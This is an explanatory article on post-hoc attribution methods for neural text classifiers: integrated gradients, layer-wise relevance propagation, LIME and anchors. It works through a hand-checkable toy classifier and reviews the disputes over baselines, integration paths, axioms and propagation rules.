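# Post-hoc explanations of neural text classifiers: integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and anchors, and the dispute over their reliability

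## Text classifiers and the explanations asked of them

A text classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a score for each of several labels. Spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative are text classifiers. Many are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody writes down the rules such a network follows, and looking at the numbers does not show why it labelled a particular review negative.

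Post-hoc explanation methods take a trained classifier and a text, and try to identify which words led to the output. Four well-known ones are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), LIME, integrated gradients and anchors, all introduced between 2015 and 2018. They can give different answers for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such disagreements to mathematical choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a word to be absent. They conclude that every method for dividing a prediction among its inputs relies on assumptions.

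### From words to a score

Neural networks compute with numbers, so a text classifier first converts text into numbers. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the token. The next steps vary between networks. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (natural language processing), Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) used a small network with few enough steps to follow from end to end. It sorted messages from twenty internet discussion groups by topic.

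The network represented each word as 300 numbers from word2vec, a ready-made table of embeddings. A layer of 800 filters then moved along the text, two words at a time. Each filter multiplies the 600 numbers in its window by 600 weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. This cut-off lets a filter give a positive output for the pair "not good" and zero for either word alone. The network then kept only each filter's largest value across the text, which left 800 numbers however long the message was. A last layer computed a score for each topic as a weighted sum of those 800 numbers. The network picked the right topic for about 80 percent of the test messages.

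The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If label k has score x_k, its probability is exp(x_k) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Some explanation methods start from the raw score and others from the probability. This choice can change the explanation, because a label's probability also depends on the scores of the other labels.

Later classifiers changed the middle of this process. An LSTM reads the text token by token, updating a memory as it goes. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer, a network in which each layer recomputes every token's numbers using the other tokens. Google first trained it to fill in blanks in ordinary text, and researchers turn it into a classifier by adding a scoring layer and training it further on labelled examples. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier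 as a function f that takes n embeddings of d numbers each and returns one number, the confidence in a label. For the purpose of explanation, all of these models fit that description.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Real networks are too large for anyone to say independently what the right explanation would be. A toy classifier with two words in its vocabulary avoids that problem. Let n be 1 if the text contains "not" and 0 if it does not, let g do the same for "good", and let the score for the label "positive" be

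F = 0.5 − 0.2n + 0.4g − 0.6ng

A score below 0.5 means that the classifier labels the text negative. There are four possible texts, ignoring word order:

| Text | n | g | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "good" | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The last term of the formula applies only when both words are present, and it represents negation. Without it, "not good" would score 0.7 and be classified as positive.

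The toy classifier can also illustrate gradients if n and g are allowed to take any value between 0 and 1, as if a word could be partly present. The gradient of F is the list of its slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The slope for g is 0.4 − 0.6n. It is +0.4 when "not" is absent, so increasing g slightly raises the score, but −0.2 when "not" is fully present, so the same increase lowers it. The slope for n is −0.2 − 0.6g, which falls from −0.2 to −0.8 as g rises from 0 to 1.

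A real network has one slope for every number in every embedding, and standard software computes all of them in a single pass backwards through the layers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the gradient to the coefficients of a linear model, which practitioners routinely inspect to see what drives a prediction. Unlike a linear model's coefficients, however, a network's slopes depend on the text. A slope also describes the effect of a tiny change, not the share of the score that a word accounts for. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, therefore call local steepness a relatively weak proxy for the value of the function.

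### Explanations from outside the model

One use of explanations is debugging. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94 percent of the held-out messages correctly. LIME, which the paper introduced, showed that for one message the classifier had relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task is a shortcut. Testing on the held-out messages did not reveal this one because they came from the same collection.

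People also want explanations that justify decisions. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, considers the patients and clients whom decisions affect, and cites the "right to explanation" that the European Union's 2016 data protection regulation introduced. A third motive is trust, where Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. All these purposes require faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did.

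A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a trained model, which stays unchanged. A self-explanation is produced by the model itself, along with its prediction. Camburu's example is a network that Lei and colleagues built in 2016, in which one part picks out a few words and a second part classifies the text from those words alone. A chat model that gives its reasons on request is a looser example. Lei and colleagues trained the two parts together, so the part that explains could influence what the classifier learned, which a post-hoc method cannot do. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that this separation is much of the appeal of post-hoc methods, since people can keep whichever model performs best and still get some account of its reasoning.

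Post-hoc methods differ in how much access to the model they need. Integrated gradients and LRP are white-box methods: integrated gradients needs the gradients of the score, and LRP needs the weights and intermediate values of every layer. LIME and anchors are black-box methods, which only submit altered versions of the text to the classifier and record its outputs. This difference matters more in practice now that companies offer many language models only through a paid interface. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that gradients are unavailable through such interfaces. Black-box methods also work on new kinds of network without adjustment. Their drawback, according to Camburu, is that a method that observes only inputs and outputs may pick up correlations between them that do not reflect the model's inner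 workings.

The methods also differ in what they return. Integrated gradients, LRP and LIME give each word an attribution, a signed number meant to measure its contribution to the output. Integrated gradients and LRP, the two white-box methods, assign a number to every entry of every embedding, and the user then adds up the numbers for each word. Anchors returns a set of words, without numbers, that is supposed to be enough to keep the prediction the same, with high probability, when other words change. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a review classifier for which "not" and "bad" together all but guarantee a positive label.

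All four methods explain one prediction at a time. Other techniques try to explain the whole model, for instance by training a decision tree to imitate it, but a tree that people can read will rarely capture everything a network does. Explanations of single predictions are limited too, because a correct explanation of one text can mislead readers about another. In the toy classifier, "good" raises the score when it stands alone and lowers it next to "not".

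### Taking a word away

Most people would test the importance of a word by crossing it out. A great deal of the field does the same: Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 existing methods, LIME among them, that work by simulating the removal of parts of the input. The simplest version is the leave-one-out score, the change in the output when a single token goes. For token i of a text x it is

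a_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

A positive number means the token was raising the score. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a variant of this to sentiment classifiers, measuring the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. Some of their most useful findings were words whose removal made the correct label more probable. "The smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" is strong praise, but "bonehead" lowered the probability their LSTM gave the correct label.

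Removing a word is difficult because a neural network has no way to represent "this word is absent". The word must be either deleted or replaced, and both change the input in more than that one word. Deletion moves the neighbouring words together. In an example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022), deleting "is" from between "metric" and "amazing" raises the attention weight, which is how heavily the transformer draws on "amazing" when recomputing "metric", from 0.07 to 0.12. Replacing "is" with the placeholder for unknown words keeps the other words in position, and the weight rises only to 0.08.

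Another candidate is the mask token, the blank that BERT learned to fill in during its first round of training. Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, ruled it out because it never appears while the classifier is being trained. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a BERT classifier that has learned the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask, which the classifier was never trained to label. Its output for that input depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights, and every leave-one-out score depends on that output. Inputs like this, which differ from those the model trained on, are called out-of-distribution.

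Kim and colleagues proposed filling the gap with real words instead. Their method uses BERT to predict replacements and averages the classifier's output over them, weighting each by its likelihood. The resulting texts look natural, but Pham and colleagues found that a word BERT can predict with near certainty gets an attribution near zero, however the classifier uses it. When "hot" is removed from "a group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives it a probability of 0.9997, so the average is almost exactly the original output. The attribution for such words stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues scrambled the classifier's weights three times.

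Hase and colleagues tested which convention disturbs a network least. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random, in five different ways, and measured how much accuracy BERT and its variant RoBERTa lost on two datasets. Despite the argument against it, the mask token was one of the two best options; the other was to block the network's attention to the removed tokens. Replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10.45 points more than masking did, and filling in plausible words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. Training the classifier on texts with gaps removed nearly all of these differences, but lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points. Such training is sensible for a new classifier, but it doesn't help explain an existing one, because the retrained network is a different model.

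The choice probably matters less for leave-one-out scores than for methods that remove many words at once. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word barely reduces a classifier's accuracy, whereas LIME in its usual form removes half the words on average. But the score for a particular sentence can change considerably even when accuracy over the whole dataset stays about the same.

A baseline represents the removal of every word at once. It is the input that stands for "no information", and a method measures contributions against it. The usual choice for images is a black picture, and for text Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting all embeddings to zero. They acknowledge that no actual text corresponds to that input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

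The toy classifier needs no such compromise, because removing a word simply sets n or g to 0, and the empty text, with its score of 0.5, can serve as the baseline. For "not good", the leave-one-out score of "not" is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and that of "good" is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. The score for "good" is correctly negative, since adding "good" to a text that already contains "not" lowers the classifier's score. The two leave-one-out scores sum to −1.0, although the classifier's score for "not good" is only 0.4 below the baseline. They differ because the −0.6 in the formula applies only when both words are present, but leave-one-out counts it in full for each. Any method whose attributions are meant to sum to −0.4 has to divide that −0.6 between "not" and "good", and the formula does not determine how.

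## Integrated gradients: adding up slopes on the way from a blank input

Integrated gradients is one answer to the question that "not good" left open, which is how to divide a joint effect between the words that produce it. Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method in 2017 to repair a failure of the plain gradient. They illustrated the failure with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

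ReLU, the cut-off used in the topic classifier described earlier, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. As x grows from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, and only x can have caused that, yet the slope at x = 2 is 0. Multiplying the slope by the input, a common way to turn gradients into attributions, also gives 0. Text classifiers can have the same problem when they are confident, because a probability close to 1 has little room left to rise and its slopes are small whatever the words contributed.

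### Averaging the slope along a line

Integrated gradients uses the slopes at all the points between the baseline and the input. The attribution of input i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α is the fraction of the straight line between them already covered. The integral is the average slope for input i along that line, and the factor in front is the distance that input i travels. For f, the slope is 1 on the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x receives an attribution of 1, the whole of the rise.

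In practice, a program samples the slope at a limited number of evenly spaced points. With five steps, the points for f are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, which gives an attribution of 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, the attribution is 0.96. The error is easy to detect because integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the exact attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 1 here. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the right value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the sum and add steps if it is off.

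This check only tests the arithmetic. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) raised the number of steps from 50 to 250 for a BERT sentiment classifier, and the average gap in the sum shrank from 0.304 to 0.055. But the attributions hardly got better at identifying words whose removal changed the prediction.

In the toy classifier, the straight line from the empty text to "not good" brings in both words at the same rate, so n = g = α. The slope for "not" is −0.2 − 0.6α, which averages −0.5, and the slope for "good" is 0.4 − 0.6α, which averages +0.1. Because each word's input rises from 0 to 1, these averages are the attributions, and they add up to the required −0.4. Integrated gradients assigns half of the −0.6 for negation to each word, whereas leave-one-out counted the full amount for both. "Good" gets a positive attribution because its own +0.4 outweighs its half of the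 negation, even though deleting "good" from "not good" would raise the score.

Other routes give different attributions. If "not" is added in full before any of "good", both words get −0.2. If "good" is added first, it gets +0.4 and "not" gets −0.8. Both routes also satisfy completeness, so choosing the straight line needs some further justification.

### The axioms and the uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues looked for that justification in axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have. They distrusted experiments because they could think of no test that would separate the possible causes of a bad result. If removing the inputs with the highest attributions barely changes the output, the method may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the altered inputs may be too strange for the result to mean anything. Their main axioms were the following.

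- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and lead to different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom, known as dummy, gives zero to any feature on which the function does not depend.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, however different their internal construction.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
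- Completeness, as defined above.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as f shows. Implementation invariance matters because training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on chance factors such as the random start, and an explanation of what the function does should not depend on which weights were learned. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because it depends only on the function's slopes, but LRP, the subject of the next section, violates it.

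The 2017 paper concluded from the axioms that only path methods, which add up slopes along some route from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only route that also preserves symmetry. It allowed one exception, for methods that average over several routes. The best known is the Shapley value, which brings in the features one at a time and averages over all possible orders. Averaging the two orders worked out above for "not good" gives −0.5 and +0.1, the same as integrated gradients, but the two methods give different results for other functions, such as one that returns the smaller of two inputs.

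Neither conclusion holds as stated. The first rested on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project among its participants. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that in that setting costs never fall when a participant demands more, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. Allowing this admits methods that the theorem excludes, such as those that use routes that double back. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if moving the features from baseline to input can never lower the output, no feature may get a negative attribution. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over routes that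 never turn back.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, refuted the second conclusion. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features start equal and end equal. They constructed a rule that takes the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others, and it also satisfies the axiom. They also found a gap in the proof of completeness, which assumed only that the function is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, meets both conditions, but adding up its slopes gives 0 rather than 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under stricter conditions that suit common networks, provided that slopes exist at almost every point along the line. They don't always exist. The function that returns the larger of two inputs has no well-defined slopes where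 the inputs are equal, so the method gives no result for a line on which they stay equal.

Lerma and Lucas still consider the straight line the simplest choice despite these objections. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) then identified sets of axioms that do single out the method. One such set combines symmetry with affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that follow a single route without turning back, only the one that uses the straight line satisfies both.

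Another of their characterisations starts from how a method should divide a product among its inputs. Suppose a function multiplies 100 copies of the first input by one copy of the second, and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the result to the first input, because it supplies 100 of the 101 factors, whereas the Shapley value attributes half to each input. Integrated gradients is the only method that divides products in proportion to the number of factors and whose attributions converge when sums of such products approximate a smooth function more and more closely. It splits the toy classifier's term −0.6ng evenly because each word is a factor once.

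The repaired theorems are useful mainly because they make their assumptions explicit. If someone finds the proportional rule for products unconvincing, the theorem that relies on it gives them no reason to prefer integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and a later section covers a theorem about what complete and linear methods cannot show. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes curved paths but still cites the original 2017 theorem that only the straight line preserves symmetry for every function.

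### Where to start from

The axioms don't specify the baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the route. Suppose the toy classifier's baseline is a text in which both words are half present, n = g = 0.5, where the score is 0.45. On the straight line from there to "not good", the slope averages −0.65 for "not" and −0.05 for "good". Each word's value rises by only 0.5, so the attributions are −0.325 and −0.025, which correctly add up to 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35. But the attribution for "good" is now negative, whereas it was positive with the empty text as the baseline. On the line from the empty text, the slope for "good" is positive for the first two thirds of the distance, which adds about 0.133, and negative for the rest, which subtracts about 0.033. Starting from the halfway point skips most of the positive stretch, so the negative part outweighs what remains.

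Both answers are correct for their own comparison, so a user needs a reason to prefer one comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that scores near zero, so that the attributions account for the whole output, and that has no signal of its own. A near-zero score is not enough by itself, because an image of a microscope can be altered imperceptibly to score zero for "elephant", and attributions measured from it could reflect the altered picture as well as the input. The near-zero condition also doesn't suit a sentiment classifier with two labels. A neutral text should score about 0.5 for "positive", as the empty text does in the toy classifier, and the attributions then explain only the departure from 0.5.

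With real text, the user has to add up the attributions of all the numbers in a word's embedding. Summing preserves completeness, but it can hide large positive and negative attributions that cancel.

The baseline also has to be a list of numbers. The 2017 paper recommends the zero vector. Many later users start from the embedding of the padding token, which fills out short texts to a common length. Enguehard objects that this embedding is untrained and could by chance lie close to that of a meaningful word. He prefers the mask token, which has at least replaced many different words during BERT's pretraining.

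In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four baselines for a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. Using tweets, film reviews and personal stories, they tested zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average of all embeddings. To judge the attributions, they measured how much the rating changed when they removed the words with the largest attributions or kept only those words. The differences between baselines were small, but the mask token was consistently the worst. They chose zeros, partly because the model's output at that baseline was closest to zero for most text lengths.

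### Points that match no word

A straight line between two embeddings passes through points that are not the embedding of any word. The network computes an output and a slope at these points, but its training on actual text did not determine what they should be. Implementation invariance therefore offers less protection than it seems to. The axiom guarantees identical attributions only for networks that give the same output for every possible list of input numbers, and two classifiers can agree on every actual text but differ on other inputs.

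The toy classifier shows how much this can matter. If we replace its term −0.6ng with −0.6ng⁵, all four texts keep exactly the same scores, because g is either 0 or 1 in any actual text. Only the behaviour at in-between values changes. By the rule for products, "good" now gets five sixths of the −0.6 and "not" gets one sixth, which brings their totals to −0.1 and −0.3. In the original classifier, "good" had +0.1. Integrated gradients therefore reverses the sign for "good", even though no experiment with real texts could distinguish the two classifiers.

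In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) tried to keep the route close to real words. Their method starts from the word's embedding and searches its nearest neighbours for a suitable next stop. It then adjusts that neighbour's numbers until each lies between the word's value and the baseline's, so that none moves away from the baseline, and repeats the search from the adjusted point. Because of the adjustment, the stops are near real words but rarely on them. For a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average distance to the nearest word was about 0.23, down from 0.344 on the straight line.

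Sanyal and Ren compared the methods on three networks and three collections of film reviews. They removed the 20 percent of words with the highest attributions and measured how much the probability of the predicted label fell, and they also tried keeping only those words. Discretized integrated gradients did better than the straight line and three other gradient-based methods in eight of the nine combinations. The evidence that closeness to real words was the reason is weaker. The correlation between distance from real words and the test result averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across the nine combinations. For DistilBERT, picking stops at random from the whole vocabulary, without searching for neighbours, also produced most of the improvement on the IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The method is also less convenient, because adding steps makes the route longer and the error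 in the sum larger. Inserting midpoints between the existing stops remedies this.

### One word at a time

Enguehard saw a different problem with fading in all the words of a sentence together. The intermediate points could form a sentence with another meaning, even if each point is close to a real word. Sequential integrated gradients therefore moves one word at a time from the mask token to its actual embedding, keeping the others in place. Enguehard tested it on the same networks and reviews as Sanyal and Ren, and repeated the comparison with the padding token as the baseline. The table gives the results for DistilBERT on one collection, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Each number is the average logarithm of the factor by which the predicted label's probability changes when the top 20 percent of words are masked, so more negative is better.

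| Route | Padding token as baseline | Mask token as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, all words together | −0.954 | −1.96 |
| Discretized, near real words | −1.222 | −1.69 |
| Sequential, one word at a time | −1.993 | −2.02 |

Changing the baseline from the padding token to the mask token helped the straight-line method far more than rerouting its path past real words. With the mask token, the straight line beat the discretized path on this measure in all nine combinations, which undermines the idea that distance from real words was the main problem. Sequential integrated gradients did best in most combinations and was the least affected by the choice of baseline.

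However, its advantage may have a simpler explanation. Completeness holds for each word separately, so the numbers for one word sum to the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked. Apart from a final rescaling, this is a leave-one-out score, which naturally does well in tests that remove words. Computing that score directly takes one extra run of the network per word, which is less computation than adding up slopes. Like other leave-one-out scores, it also counts the negation in "not good" twice.

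The method also takes more computation. For a sentence of 25 words it needs 25 times as many slopes, although Enguehard found that 10 steps per word still beat 250 steps on the ordinary line. Aghababaei and colleagues measured 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45, and found a gain on only one of their two measures, and only for texts of up to ten tokens. They used the zero baseline, so their results aren't directly comparable with Enguehard's, but together the two studies give little reason to expect the method to do better on a new classifier.

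Newer alternatives have not replaced the straight-line path for text. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) places evenly spaced points on the line and swaps each for a nearby word. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses an idea developed for images and introduces the input's broad patterns before its details. The straight line scored highest on three of four sentiment classifiers, and the plain slope multiplied by the embedding scored highest on the fourth.

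The single-slope method also did well in a larger comparison. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to six language models of one to four billion parameters. The models predicted the next word in stories and translations, which amounts to classification with the whole vocabulary as labels. The study replaced the tokens each method ranked most influential with zeros and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. Integrated gradients with 20 steps was clearly ahead in one of the twelve combinations of model and task, clearly behind in six, and level or within 0.01 in the other five. The 2017 argument against using a single slope is mathematically sound, but the additional slopes rarely helped for these models.

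### What people have used it for

Sundararajan and colleagues first applied integrated gradients to a text classifier using a network that reads a question and predicts whether it calls for a number, a date, a name or other text, or yes or no. They used the zero baseline and looked at which words had the largest attributions. Many made sense. "How many" pointed to a number, and so did "total number", which they suggested could become a rule in a hand-written system. But in a question about whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish, "charles" had a large attribution for the yes/no label. A first name has nothing to do with the type of answer, so this looks like a shortcut. The paper presents only the highlighted question as evidence, though replacing the name with another would have been a simple way to confirm it.

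The 2017 method is still in use. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) applies it to two versions of Phi-3, a small language model, to find out which parts of a prompt lead the model to classify it as a test rather than real use. The study uses 300 prompts, a zero baseline and 50 steps, sums the attributions over the embedding dimensions, and pools each token's scores across prompts. It discards the attributions for the instructions wrapped around each prompt, so the rest need not add up to the change in output.

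The choice of baseline is also open to question here. Phi-3 is autoregressive, which means it learned by predicting the next token, not by filling in blanks. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), such models have no trained baseline because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. That paper's language model was trained with a mask token, and its developers use the mask embedding as the baseline.

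## Layer-wise relevance propagation: passing the score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs the classifier once on the actual text, takes the score of one label and divides it among the numbers in the last layer. It then divides each share among the numbers in the layer before, and so on back to the embeddings. Each number's share is called its relevance. Unlike integrated gradients, LRP needs no baseline and no path from a baseline to the input. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to find out which pixels of an image had led to a label.

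LRP uses only values computed from the real text, whereas integrated gradients also evaluates the network at points that match no word. But LRP requires the user to choose a rule for dividing relevance at each kind of step in the network, and these rules can change the explanation as much as the choice of baseline can in integrated gradients.

### The rule for one neuron

LRP follows the conservation principle, which requires the relevances in every layer to add up to the score. Completeness, the corresponding property of integrated gradients, constrains only the total at the input. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) describe LRP's version as particularly strong because it can apply to each layer, component or even neuron. Conservation does not determine how much relevance each input of a neuron should get.

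For text, the usual answer is the epsilon rule. Suppose neuron j computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij + b_j, and has received relevance R_j from the layer above. Input i then gets

R_{i←j} = z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) × R_j

where ε is a small positive number. An input that feeds several neurons adds up what it gets from each of them. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron without a constant, the neuron's value is 4. When it has relevance 2, the inputs get 3 and −1 (ignoring ε), which add up to 2 again.

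The ε prevents division by numbers close to zero. If the contributions are 5 and −4.99, the neuron's value is only 0.01, and a relevance of 1 would be split into 500 and −499. With ε = 0.01 the denominator doubles, and the inputs get 250 and −249.5. Both are still far larger in magnitude than the original relevance, and they add up to 0.5, so ε has absorbed half the relevance. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) cites such unstable values in deep networks as the reason for the epsilon rule.

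The constant b_j also contributes to the neuron's value. Some versions of LRP divide its share equally among the inputs, which preserves the total. Others leave the share with the constant, so the words' relevances don't add up to the score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) therefore describes relevance as conserved except for what constants and stabilisers absorb. ReLU and similar functions that act on one number at a time pass their relevance back unchanged.

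### Convolutional classifiers

Arras and colleagues were the first to apply LRP to text, in 2016, using the topic classifier with 800 two-word filters described at the start. They start with one topic's score before the softmax and ignore the other topics. They divide this score among the 800 filter outputs in proportion to their contributions. Each output is the filter's largest value in the message, so all of its relevance goes to the pair of words where that maximum occurred. The epsilon rule then divides that relevance among the pair's 600 embedding numbers. A word's attribution is the sum of the relevances of its 300 numbers over all the filters. A word that is in none of these pairs gets exactly zero.

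To test the attributions, Arras and colleagues deleted words from 4,963 messages by setting their embeddings to zero. They compared LRP with squared slopes, a common measure of sensitivity. For correctly classified messages, deleting the words with the highest relevance lowered accuracy faster than deleting those with the largest squared slopes. For misclassified messages, deleting the words with the lowest relevance for the true topic raised accuracy. Squared slopes did worse than random choice at this second task, partly because they are never negative and so cannot distinguish a word that counts against a topic from one that has no effect. The experiment shows that the signs of LRP scores carry information, but squared slopes were a weak baseline.

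LRP has also helped people repair classifiers. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, trained small convolutional networks in which 30 features fed the last layer. They used LRP to trace each feature, rather than a label's score, back to the phrases that activated it, and displayed the phrases as a word cloud. Crowd workers judged which label each cloud suggested. If a cloud full of phrases like "love my" supported the negative label, the feature was faulty. Switching off faulty features and retraining the last layer improved classifiers that had learned from biased or unrepresentative data. This result didn't depend much on how LRP divides relevance, because tracing a feature back in these networks amounts to looking up the phrase that gave the filter its maximum.

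### Gates and signals

LSTMs need an additional rule because the epsilon rule covers only weighted sums, and LSTMs also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the text. At each word, an LSTM multiplies its stored memory by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, which determines how much of the memory to keep. Other gates control how much new information enters.

In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) gave all the relevance of a product to the signal, the number that the gate multiplies, and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already affected the result. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product contributes little to the next layer and receives little relevance to pass on.

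Arras and colleagues applied this rule to an LSTM that sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. In the examples they display, "not" and "n't" counted towards "very negative" before words like "good" or "funny", and against it before "waste" or "horrible". The attributions therefore reflected negation even though the gates received no relevance. In a deletion test on 1,849 sentences, LRP again did better than squared gradients, and leaving the constants' share of the relevance with them worked slightly better than dividing it among the inputs. The network's accuracy was a mediocre 46.3 percent, and Arras and colleagues point out that the quality of the classifier limits the quality of the explanations.

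The toy classifier shows how much the rule for products matters. Its only product is the negation term. We can treat the classifier as a small network in which one neuron multiplies n by g and the output neuron adds 0.5, −0.2n, 0.4g and −0.6 times that product. For "not good" the score is 0.1. With ε set to zero and the constant keeping its share, the epsilon rule splits this score into 0.5 for the constant, −0.2 for "not", +0.4 for "good" and −0.6 for the product. The −0.6 must then be divided between the two words.

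- If both words get half, "not" ends up with −0.5 and "good" with +0.1, the same attributions as from integrated gradients.
- If "not" is the gate, "good" gets all of the −0.6, and both words end up with −0.2.
- If "good" is the gate, "not" ends up with −0.8 and "good" with +0.4.

All three results conserve relevance, with 0.5 left on the constant, but the sign of the relevance for "good" depends on the rule. An LSTM's architecture determines which units are gates, whereas in the toy classifier either word could be treated as the gate, and only the reader's knowledge of English suggests choosing "not".

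How we distribute the constant can also change the sign of a word's score. Arras and colleagues divided it equally among a neuron's inputs in 2016. If we do the same with the 0.5 here, "good" becomes positive under both rules. Equal splitting gives −0.25 for "not" and +0.35 for "good", and treating "not" as the gate gives about −0.03 and +0.13.

### Two versions for transformers

Transformers have the same problem in every layer. To update a token, an attention head computes a weighted sum of vectors called values, one for each token in the text. It computes the weights by comparing a query, derived from the token being updated, with a key derived from each token, then applying a softmax to the results. Each term of the sum is therefore a weight multiplied by a value, and both depend on the text.

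*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to measure the relevance of a transformer's attention heads, but did not trace relevance back to the input words. Ali and colleagues later examined the errors that arise when relevance is passed all the way back to the input. They began by multiplying each input by its slope, which for weighted sums is the same as the epsilon rule with ε = 0. In attention heads, this generally fails to preserve the total relevance because the attention weights vary with the tokens. The failure is much worse in layer normalisation, which rescales numbers to a standard spread. Doubling all its inputs leaves its output almost unchanged, so the products of slope and input add up to nearly zero, and almost all the relevance is lost.

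Their remedy was to treat the attention weights and the scale factor in layer normalisation as constants while computing the explanation. Later papers call this CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It is easy to program, because one command at each of these places blocks the gradient, and multiplying the resulting input gradient by the input gives the LRP result. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that holding the weights fixed is the same as the LSTM rule, with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal. A word therefore gets no relevance for directing a head's attention to another word.

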